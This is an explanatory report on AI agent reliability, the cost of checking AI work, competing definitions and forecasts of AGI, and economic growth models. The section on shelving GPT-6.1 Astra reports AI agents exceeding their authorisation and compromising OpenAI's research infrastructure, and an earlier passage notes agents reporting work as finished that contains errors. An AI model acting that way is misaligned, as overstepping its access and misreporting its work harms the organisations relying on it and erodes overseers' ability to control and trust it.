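Being able to tell good answers from bad ones may matter more to users than consistency. The tracker measures how often an agent is more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent gets 80% of tasks right but scores only 0.54, so its confidence barely helps a user find the 20% it gets wrong.

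Two tests cannot represent all the work agents do, and 26 airline tasks are a small sample. The team also used only one software set-up per test, and another might produce different results. The evidence best supports the narrower claim that, on these tests, models that gave more correct answers did not become correspondingly better at repeating them or at recognising their own failures.

### How often people step in

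Figures from companies that use agents in their own work show how much supervision the agents need. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks on their own.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Someone therefore has to check the work even when the agent reports no problem.

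Counting only final successes would hide much of this supervision and greatly overstate what the agents could do alone. In OpenAI's earlier data, which ran to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

Naam uses this kind of data to calculate 80% horizons of about 9 minutes for Google's internal work and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. METR's chart shows 4 hours for Mythos Preview, so Naam concludes that the famous charts of AI progress are wrong about real work.

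Part of this difference comes from the human times used for comparison. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. A task that takes a newcomer 4 hours might then take OpenAI's own researchers 24 minutes, not far from Naam's figure of 16 minutes. The internal figures are still a better guide for a company that wants to replace experienced staff, because those staff already know the work.

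### How long it takes to reach a low failure rate

Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate on their office tasks halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. The best models failed roughly 30% of the time in the third quarter of 2025. Reducing that to 1% requires log₂(30), or about 4.9, halvings, which would take 11 to 14 years at that pace. The failure rate would reach 10% by about 2029 or 2030 and 1% between 2036 and 2039.

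These dates depend on how the trend continues. If the log-odds of success instead rise steadily, as in the study's projections to 2030, the failure rate would take about nine years to fall from 30% to 1%, because it would halve faster once it is low.

OpenAI's figures imply faster improvement. Between March and October 2026, failures fell from 77% to 54% on tasks of two to four hours, equivalent to halving every 14 months. On tasks of four to eight hours, they fell from 87% to 65%, equivalent to halving every 17 months. At those rates, going from 30% to 1% would take between five and a half and seven years. But these are one company's estimates of its own agents over seven months, and the agents' failure rates were still far above 30%. Improvement may also slow once only the hardest cases remain.

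METR's data suggest a still faster change for software. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If METR's curve held at that level, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. With horizons doubling every four months, the 99% horizon would reach 16 hours in a little over two years. The estimate is rough because Fithian found that the relationship between task length and difficulty breaks down at around 10 minutes, but METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

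The difference between two years and more than a decade comes largely from how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's data it falls steeply, so as horizons lengthen, systems quickly become highly reliable on shorter tasks. On office tasks, length matters little, so reliability improves only if success rises at all lengths.

Several developments could speed up progress on office work. The MIT study tested single answers written without tools, whereas current agents can look up facts, test a spreadsheet and revise a draft. Training aimed at office tasks may also raise success rates faster than general improvements did. The study included no models newer than August 2025, so it doesn't cover the latest training of this kind or models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

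But the study's pace is an upper bound, as the paper states, and a measured failure rate of 1% may be unreachable at any pace. If experienced workers would reject 3% of good answers because their tastes differ, no system could score above 97%.

### What failure rate an employer can accept

Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does and how easily someone can catch it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work. The same agent could be unacceptable where its output takes effect immediately.

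In an invented example, a task costs $60 when a person does it and $2 when an AI system does it. A reviewer checks the output for $15 and catches every failure, and a person then redoes each failed task for $60. If the AI fails 10% of the time, checked work costs 2 + 15 + 0.10 × 60 = $23 on average. At a failure rate of 1%, it costs $17.60. The table shows the average cost of leaving the work unchecked.

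| Cost of an undetected error | Unchecked, 10% failures | Unchecked, 1% failures | Checking pays if failures exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $12 | $3 | 37.5% |
| $1,000 | $102 | $12 | 1.6% |
| $10,000 | $1,002 | $102 | 0.15% |

The last column comes from comparing the cost of unchecked use with the cost of checking the work and redoing failures. If *f* is the failure rate, *L* the cost of an error, *c* the cost of checking and *h* the cost of redoing the work, unchecked use is cheaper when *f* is below *c*/(*L* − *h*). For a draft that costs $100 to fix, an employer could tolerate more than one failure in three. For a payment where an error could cost $10,000, a 99% success rate is far too low to drop the reviewer.

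When checking is expensive, much of the benefit disappears. If a review takes as long as the original task and costs $60, checked AI work always costs more than having a person do the task. The employer can then save money with the AI only by leaving its work unchecked, and if an error costs $1,000, that requires a failure rate below 5.8%. At a failure rate of 10%, the AI would save $37 per task with the cheap check and nothing with the expensive one. This may be one reason coding assistants spread early, since automated tests can check code at little cost.

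Predictable failures also reduce the cost of checking. Suppose the system that fails 10% of the time could flag a fifth of its outputs as doubtful, and those included all its failures. The reviewer would check only the flagged outputs, and the average cost would fall from $23 to $11. This saving isn't possible with an agent like the most accurate one on Princeton's tracker, whose confidence is barely better than guessing at telling successes from failures.

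The example assumes that the employer knows the average cost of an error. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. If one failure in a thousand costs $10 million and the rest cost nothing, the average is $10,000, but a company could see hundreds of harmless failures and wrongly conclude that errors cost nothing. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a separate requirement and leave it out of their overall reliability score. In their airline tests, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

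### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that the company had shelved the release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

This kind of failure may not show up in a success rate. An agent can complete its task and still open an account it should not have touched, and a test that checks only the result will count the run as a success. The risk also grows with use. An agent that oversteps once in a thousand tasks would do so about once a day at a company that gives it a thousand tasks a day.

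Such a failure had recently disrupted OpenAI's work. On 20 July, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release then stopped for two weeks. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra, so its concerns about GPT-6.1 did not delay the release of later, more capable models for long.

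## Where the minimal threshold has been set

A failure rate measures performance on one kind of task. Calling a system broadly capable also requires choosing the tasks, the people whose performance it must match, the share of tasks it must pass, and whether strengths can offset weaknesses. People who make public claims about AGI often specify none of these. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined OpenAI's Greg Brockman in claiming that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither named a definition or a test.

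Researchers and forecasters have been more specific, though most of their proposals still leave at least one of the four choices open.

### Legg's minimal AGI

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, first tried to define intelligence without referring to people. His doctoral work defined an agent's intelligence as its performance across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. In Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 podcast interview, Legg explained that an environment's simplicity, and therefore its weight, depends on an arbitrary choice of reference computer. The score also can't be computed exactly. Legg therefore came to prefer human intelligence as the yardstick, because we know that it exists and that it has changed the world.

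Shane Legg now describes a three-stage scale, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including rare achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Artificial superintelligence goes beyond that.

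Legg's test for minimal AGI starts with a large collection of tests covering typical cognitive tasks, and measurements of how well people do on them. If a system matches people on all of these, teams of testers with access to every detail of the system then spend months looking for a typical cognitive task that it fails. If they find none, Legg would say that the system has reached minimal AGI.

A system fails Legg's test if there is one ordinary task it can't do, however well it does everything else. The test doesn't require expertise, though. It would include following the plot of a film, which most people can do, but not drafting a merger agreement, which few can. A system could therefore pass and still be of little use to a law firm. The result also depends on how hard the testers look for gaps. Legg accepts that they may miss one, but argues that it wouldn't matter in practice if determined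 people couldn't find it.

### Percentile levels

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Legg and colleagues, replaces the single threshold with five levels and matches some earlier definitions of AGI to them.

| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Earlier definition at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg |
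| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's charter |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | |

From the Competent level upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. To test English writing, for example, researchers would compare the system with people who are literate and fluent in English. If only one adult in a hundred can do a task, the median member of that group is better at it than 99.5% of all adults. For such rare skills, the Competent level therefore requires much more than a typical person can do, even though Morris and colleagues place Legg's definition at that level.

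They do not say what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect the figure to be very high but below 100%, because people are generally intelligent despite having gaps. Yet they also write that testers can rule a system out by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't. A system that passed 95% of a benchmark could therefore meet the first standard but fail the second. To address this, they propose a benchmark that testers keep extending. Once a system passes the great majority of the tasks, including new ones, any undiscovered failures are probably too unusual to matter.

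The framework leaves out physical work but includes learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models Emerging because they reached the Competent level only on some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding.

### Ten abilities and a score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on human test scores. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

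| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Many of the questions are easy for people, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's, but three abilities did not improve. The most serious weakness was storing new long-term memories, where both models scored zero, because an employee who couldn't do this would have to relearn the job every day.

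The equal weights favour breadth, but they have the odd result that speed, which includes reaction time and typing speed, counts as much as reasoning. Without speed, GPT-5 would score 54 out of 90, or 60%.

Hendrycks and colleagues intend the score to measure human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". They test abilities that educated people commonly have, leave out specialised professional knowledge, and do not claim that the total score predicts automation. GPT-5's score of 57% is therefore not an estimate of how much of a job it could do.

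The total also provides little information about current systems. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The framework is a specification that people apply by hand, so new models aren't scored automatically, and any score that others work out for a 2026 model will depend on the questions they choose.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

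In March 2026, Google DeepMind published its own list of cognitive faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Morris. The paper argues that earlier benchmarks do not cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare AI with people carefully enough. It names eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

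Their protocol has three stages:

1. Test the AI system on many tasks for each faculty, using questions that it cannot have seen and that an independent party has checked.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
3. Work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty, and present the ten percentages as a profile.

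Burnell and colleagues interpret three possible profiles rather than giving an overall score or an official pass mark. A system below the human median on any faculty will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. One above the median on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real-world situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

Few ordinary people would fit the middle profile, which requires median performance on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, which makes the share larger. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. Under the same assumptions, the threshold would have to drop to roughly the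 14th percentile on each faculty for half of the sample to pass. A threshold based on "the median human" needs to specify whether a system must match the median on each ability or only be as capable overall as a median person.

Nobody can apply the whole protocol yet, because many of the tests don't exist. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems.

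### Thresholds built for forecasting

Forecasters need a definition that someone can check later, and several have tied theirs to work, as Nilsson did with his employment test. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

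- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this definition very demanding. A system may fall short on a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, but strength in one occupation can't make up for weakness in another. A system that met the standard on 89% of an actuary's tasks and on all the tasks of every other profession would not be AGI. The standard is how professionals performed in 2025, so it does not rise if workers later improve with the help of AI.

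The forecasting website Metaculus has a much easier threshold, which it calls "weakly general AI". A single system must pass a Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human), answer 90% of a set of common-sense language puzzles, reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. These results are relatively easy to check, but none of them involves paid work, so a system could achieve all four and still be unable to hold a job.

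Metaculus also asks about a stronger form of general AI, defined to include robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises this definition as both too strict and too lax. Robots lag behind other AI, so a system might do remote jobs or help with research long before it qualified. But the definition does not require long independent projects or new scientific insights, so a system might qualify without being able to do most remote jobs.

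The table sets the proposals side by side.

| Proposal | Tasks | People it must match | Share it must pass | Can strengths offset weaknesses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's minimal AGI | Cognitive tasks people typically do | Typical people | All that testers can find | No |
| Competent AGI | Non-physical tasks, including learning | Median adult with the skill | "Most", with no figure | Some failures are allowed |
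| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities | Well-educated adult | 100% | Only in scores below 100% |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten cognitive faculties | Adults with upper secondary education | Not set | No overall score |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Non-physical work | 90th-percentile professional | 90% in every occupation | Not between occupations |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests | Varies by test | All four | No |

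### One profile under three rules

Whether a system passes a threshold can depend only on whether its strengths may offset its weaknesses. Suppose a hypothetical system needs 80% to count as broadly capable. On the ten abilities used by Hendrycks and colleagues, it scores 100% in reading and writing and in mathematics, 95% in general knowledge, 90% in reasoning and in speed, 85% in auditory processing, 80% in visual processing and in working memory, 70% in retrieving memories, and 20% in storing new ones. Its average is 81%, so it passes if the threshold applies to the average but fails if it applies to each ability.

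The system passes if its ten scores are combined with an arithmetic mean, which gives 81%. It fails with a geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the scores, which gives 75%. It fails by a wide margin if only the weakest ability counts, because that score is 20%.

Developers now have 40 points of improvement to distribute. They could add 10 points to each of four abilities that are already decent (auditory processing, visual processing, working memory and memory retrieval), or put all 40 into memory storage.

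| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 81% | 75% | 20% |
| 10 points more on four decent abilities | 85% | 79% | 20% |
| 40 points more on memory storage | 85% | 84% | 60% |

Both plans are equally good under the arithmetic mean. Under the geometric mean, only the work on memory raises the system above the threshold, because this mean depends on proportional changes. Halving any one of the ten scores lowers it by about 7%, whether the score falls from 100% to 50% or from 20% to 10%. Under the minimum rule, the system fails with either plan, but only the work on memory brings it closer to passing.

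Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes the case against the arithmetic mean. Reasoning depends on working memory, and learning depends on lasting memories, so a severe weakness in one ability limits the others. Fourati therefore uses a family of averages in which a number *p* sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses:

AGIₚ = [ (1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢᵖ ]^(1/*p*)

Here *s*ᵢ is the score on ability *i* and *n* is the number of abilities. When *p* = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. As *p* approaches negative infinity, it approaches the lowest score. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

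| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Average over *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 58% here, one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues now give. Its geometric mean of 16% needs more caution. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number. The published result corresponds to a floor of about a millionth of full marks. With a floor of 1%, the geometric mean would be 39%. No memory test could distinguish a true ability of 1% from one of a millionth, so the 16% is largely a product of the chosen floor, and the 24% also depends on it.

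Fourati also points out that the 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because the 24% and the puzzle scores measure different things and could easily be similar by chance.

A better argument for the stricter rules is that they respond more to progress in a model's weakest areas. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 that improves only in memory storage, from 0% to 30%. Based on the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, this would raise the arithmetic mean from 57% to 60% and the geometric mean from 0% to 54%. The three-point rise arguably understates how much a model has changed when it starts to remember what it learns.

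The choice of averaging rule matters less to the definition of AGI than Fourati implies. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name AGI for a score of 100%, which a system can reach under any of the rules only by scoring 100% in every ability. The choice does affect scores below 100%, so it would matter to anyone who set the threshold at 90%. A system with perfect scores in nine abilities and no lasting memory would have an arithmetic mean of exactly 90%.

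The minimum also has a problem as a measure of general intelligence, because a deaf adult would score close to zero on auditory processing and fail, however capable they were otherwise. People get around such gaps by using other abilities or getting help, and AI systems may be able to do the same. The minimum makes more sense when the system has to work alone and the work needs every ability on the list.

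### Typical people or experts

In 2023, Legg wrote on X that by AGI he meant a system that does better than a typical person on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He added that if some people now wanted a bar that most humans would fail, this only showed how much progress there had been. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused him of moving the goalposts and, in a newsletter post, compared the new wording to lowering a basketball rim from 10 feet to 7. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, so a calculator that was only better than the average person at it would be of little use.

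Marcus prefers a definition he proposed about a year and a half earlier, in which AGI is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to human intelligence. He writes that he asked Legg about it at the time and that it caused no controversy. He had also offered Elon Musk a bet on five tasks, two of which ordinary people could not do without training. The tasks included writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form.

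The online essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* makes the opposite complaint. Many people define AGI as a system that can do anything a human can do on a computer. Because that includes anything Einstein could do, the definition requires genius in every field at once, which no person has ever had. People then treat AGI as a human-level milestone and call it distant because AI fails a test that nearly all humans would also fail. The essay proposes calling a system AGI when it can do what the average person can do, and keeping "superintelligence" for one that matches the best people at everything.

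One reader replied that a definition is bad if it *includes* most humans. This reader argued that humanity's power comes from achievements most people aren't capable of, and that for years warnings about AGI referred to systems with that kind of power. The essay's author answered that those warnings were mostly about superintelligence, which already has its own name. Another reader pointed out that the median person in the world doesn't know the rules of chess, though we would expect AGI to play a decent game, and suggested comparing AI with the median person after a month of training. The author accepted a version of this in which both the person and the AI get whatever training the task requires.

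That amendment would considerably expand the list of tasks in Legg's threshold, from what people typically do to what they could typically learn. With enough training, a median person can learn bookkeeping or basic programming, so the list would cover a good deal of paid work.

Much of the disagreement between Marcus and Legg concerns reliability rather than expertise. The calculator example is about a machine that makes mistakes, and most of the failures Marcus listed in 2023 involved ordinary abilities, such as answering questions about a film, summarising a text without inventing facts, and following the rules of a game after an explanation. A system with those failures would not pass Legg's test either. If the test also required a system to make errors no more often than a typical person, it would address most of Marcus's objection without requiring expert skills. They would still disagree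 about tasks like the 10,000 lines of code.

Marcus has since supported other standards. He and 32 others co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard, a level somewhere between a typical person and an expert. According to AGI Society, he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage also proposed ten varied tasks and would treat success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality. A system could meet that standard while failing two tasks completely, but Legg's test would not allow complete failure on any typical task.

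Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a higher threshold than Legg. He defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities. According to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026), he has suggested an "Einstein test", which involves training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity. In Business Standard's *Modern systems good but inconsistent* (2026), he also objects to the unevenness of current systems, saying that they can win gold medals at mathematics Olympiads and still make elementary mistakes, whereas human experts do not get trivial problems wrong.

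A system might meet one of these demands and fail the other, for example by rediscovering general relativity while still making elementary mistakes. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026, AI helped to produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. Human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Hardly any mathematician could have contributed as much as the AI did, but the proof does not show whether the same system can do everything a typical office worker can. An expert standard is harder to meet than a typical one only if it also includes the typical tasks.

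*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean roughly median human-level intelligence. It leaves the boundary vague because an exact line hardly matters to its subject, which is how systems might get from that level to far beyond it. A company choosing what to automate, or a forecaster deciding whether a prediction came true, needs a more exact definition.

### How the forecast date moves with the definition

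Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of "AGI" range from 2027 to the middle of the century. The earliest, in an annual report by the investor Nathan Benaich, consists of the words "AGI 2027". The report does not define AGI, as Jason Lee (2026) notes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article whose title asks whether the prediction can be scored. Benaich's team grades its forecasts every year. It judged two of the previous ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong, but this one will be hard to grade without a definition.

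The other forecasts come with at least a rough threshold.

| Threshold | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Legg | November 2026 | 65% chance by 2028 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus users | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| All human cognitive abilities | Hassabis | February 2026 | 2031 to 2034 |
| General AI, including robotics | Metaculus users | July 2026 | October 2032 |
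| Better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Superforecasters | April to May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| The same | AI experts | April to May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |

These rows differ in both the forecaster and the definition, so comparing answers from the same people better shows the effect of the definition alone. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, and Metaculus users put about four years between their two thresholds. The gap is much wider on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and superforecasters expect it by 2028, but both groups put AGI about 20 years later. These forecasters doubt that AI will soon beat top professionals in every occupation, though they are not especially pessimistic about software.

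Most of the apparent gap of several years between Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts comes from their different definitions of AGI. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, Legg's estimate of three to six years from minimal to full AGI puts full AGI between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis said in February 2026 that AGI in his sense was five to eight years away, which gives the same range.

Experts also expect AGI later than the Forecasting Research Institute's dates suggest, because those dates apply only if AGI arrives this century. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it probably becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. Legg's estimate has no such condition, so his forecast differs from the experts' by more than the 22 years between 2028 and 2050.

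Forecasts also vary with who makes them. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters used the same definition as Metaculus and gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2048, according to 80,000 Hours. They answered before ChatGPT came out, which explains part of the difference from Metaculus's current date. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but accuracy over 18 months may not carry over to 25 years.

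Legg has expected AGI around 2028 since at least 2023, when he spoke to Patel. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and considered it premature to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. By the end of November he had raised the figure to 65%. Inc. Russia links the change to that month's results in mathematics and physics, many of which still lacked independent checks. By Legg's own definitions, such results are better evidence of progress towards full AGI than towards minimal AGI, which depends on closing the remaining gaps in ordinary abilities.

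## How much breadth economic scenarios assume

Economic forecasts usually depend on how much of the economy's work AI can do and what happens to the rest, not on whether a system counts as AGI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) sorts earlier research into three schools by how broadly each expects AI to replace human labour. Daron Acemoglu, the most sceptical, estimates that realistic adoption would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because most tasks AI can affect are worth little, can't yet be reliably automated, or both. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in the middle group, estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. Over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate amounts to a gain of 0.7%, and theirs to as much as 14%. Researchers at the optimistic end study models in which AI does nearly all work, including research, and growth rises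 to many times its historical rate.

### What economists expect by 2030

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, respondents forecast the US economy up to 2050. They also estimated the likelihood of three scenarios for AI in 2030. The last row of the table gives the economists' average estimates for these scenarios.

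| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Runs laboratory systems that rapidly improve solar cells | Cuts research that takes years to months or days |
| Freelance programming | Does half of the one-day jobs | Does almost all five-day jobs | Surpasses every freelance software engineer |
| Other cognitive work | Tops up an online grocery order | Manages complex business roles | Surpasses paralegals, clerical workers and customer service agents |
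| Physical work | Unloads dishwashers in some homes | Does the dishes as fast as people and drives anywhere they can | Helps in any home or factory |
| Probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely firms use it. An ability counts only if a system can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today, a stricter standard than that of most benchmarks. Economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61%, AI experts 62%, the public 59% and superforecasters 55%. Respondents answered before Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so some might now give the slow scenario a lower probability.

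Their economic forecasts are much less dramatic than the scenarios. The median respondent in every group expects growth of 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect over the medium run. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects growth of 3.5%, which would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast ($54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion). The share of adults in the labour force would fall from 62.6% to 55%, and AI would be responsible for about half of the decline, or 10 million jobs. These are big changes, but the United States had a decade of growth above 3.5% as recently as 1992–2001.

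The survey provides little information about uneven progress. Karger and colleagues told respondents that some abilities might advance slowly and others fast, but asked them to choose the scenario that fitted best overall. Someone who expected superhuman programming and clumsy robots had to choose a scenario that was wrong about one of them.

### Disagreement about effects rather than capability

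Each respondent gave a probability for each scenario and a growth forecast under it, so the researchers could separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about the economy. The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

As a simplified example, suppose forecasters expect average growth of 2.3% in the slow scenario, 2.5% in the moderate one and 3.5% in the rapid one, and each scenario has the probability the economists gave it. The variance between these averages is about 0.15. If forecasts within each scenario typically differ from that scenario's average by one percentage point, the variance within scenarios is 1. Differences between scenarios then account for 0.15 of the total variance of 1.15, or 13%, so learning which scenario will happen would settle only a small part of the disagreement.

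This result depends on economists expecting only modest growth even from rapid progress. If they expected 15% growth in the rapid scenario, the differences between scenarios would account for 95% of the variance. The finding therefore reflects most of these experts' view that even AI that surpasses people at most tasks would not change growth much. It does not show that capability is unimportant for growth. The economists are also not confident in their forecasts, since their 80% interval for growth in 2050 under rapid progress runs from 1% to 7%.

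In their written explanations, some economists pointed to sectors where human labour would remain a bottleneck. Others cited the decades that passed before electricity and computers raised productivity, or the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

### Why every task can be essential

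Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, have built a model of the first of these obstacles. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat output as the product of many tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. Firms use whichever is cheaper, and automation means switching a task from people to machines. Leaving out differences in the tasks' importance, output is

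*Y* = [ Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here *Y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that people or machines produce, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. A scarce task then adds a large term to the sum, which holds output down, while a plentiful task adds almost nothing.

For example, with two tasks and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes *Y* = 1/(1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂). Ten units of each task give an output of 5. If AI raises the first task to 100 units, output rises to 9.1, and an unlimited amount of the first task would raise it only to 10. Output can never exceed the amount of the scarcest task, which is why Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. If σ were 2, output would be (√*Y*₁ + √*Y*₂)², and increasing one task alone could raise it without limit.

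Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, based partly on studies of how easily firms can replace labour with capital. A review of these studies puts the average elasticity at 0.3, though some recent estimates reach 0.7. In Jones and Tonetti's model, these figures are upper limits for σ, because firms can also replace labour by automating more tasks.

The other evidence is business spending on computing. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper. The data end before 2026, so they don't cover the latest spending on data centres.

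The same model suggests that past growth came mostly from extending machines to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of US business productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, even with the machines they already used improving at the historical pace. The estimate is rough, since it falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134%, more than all the growth that occurred, if σ is 0.5.

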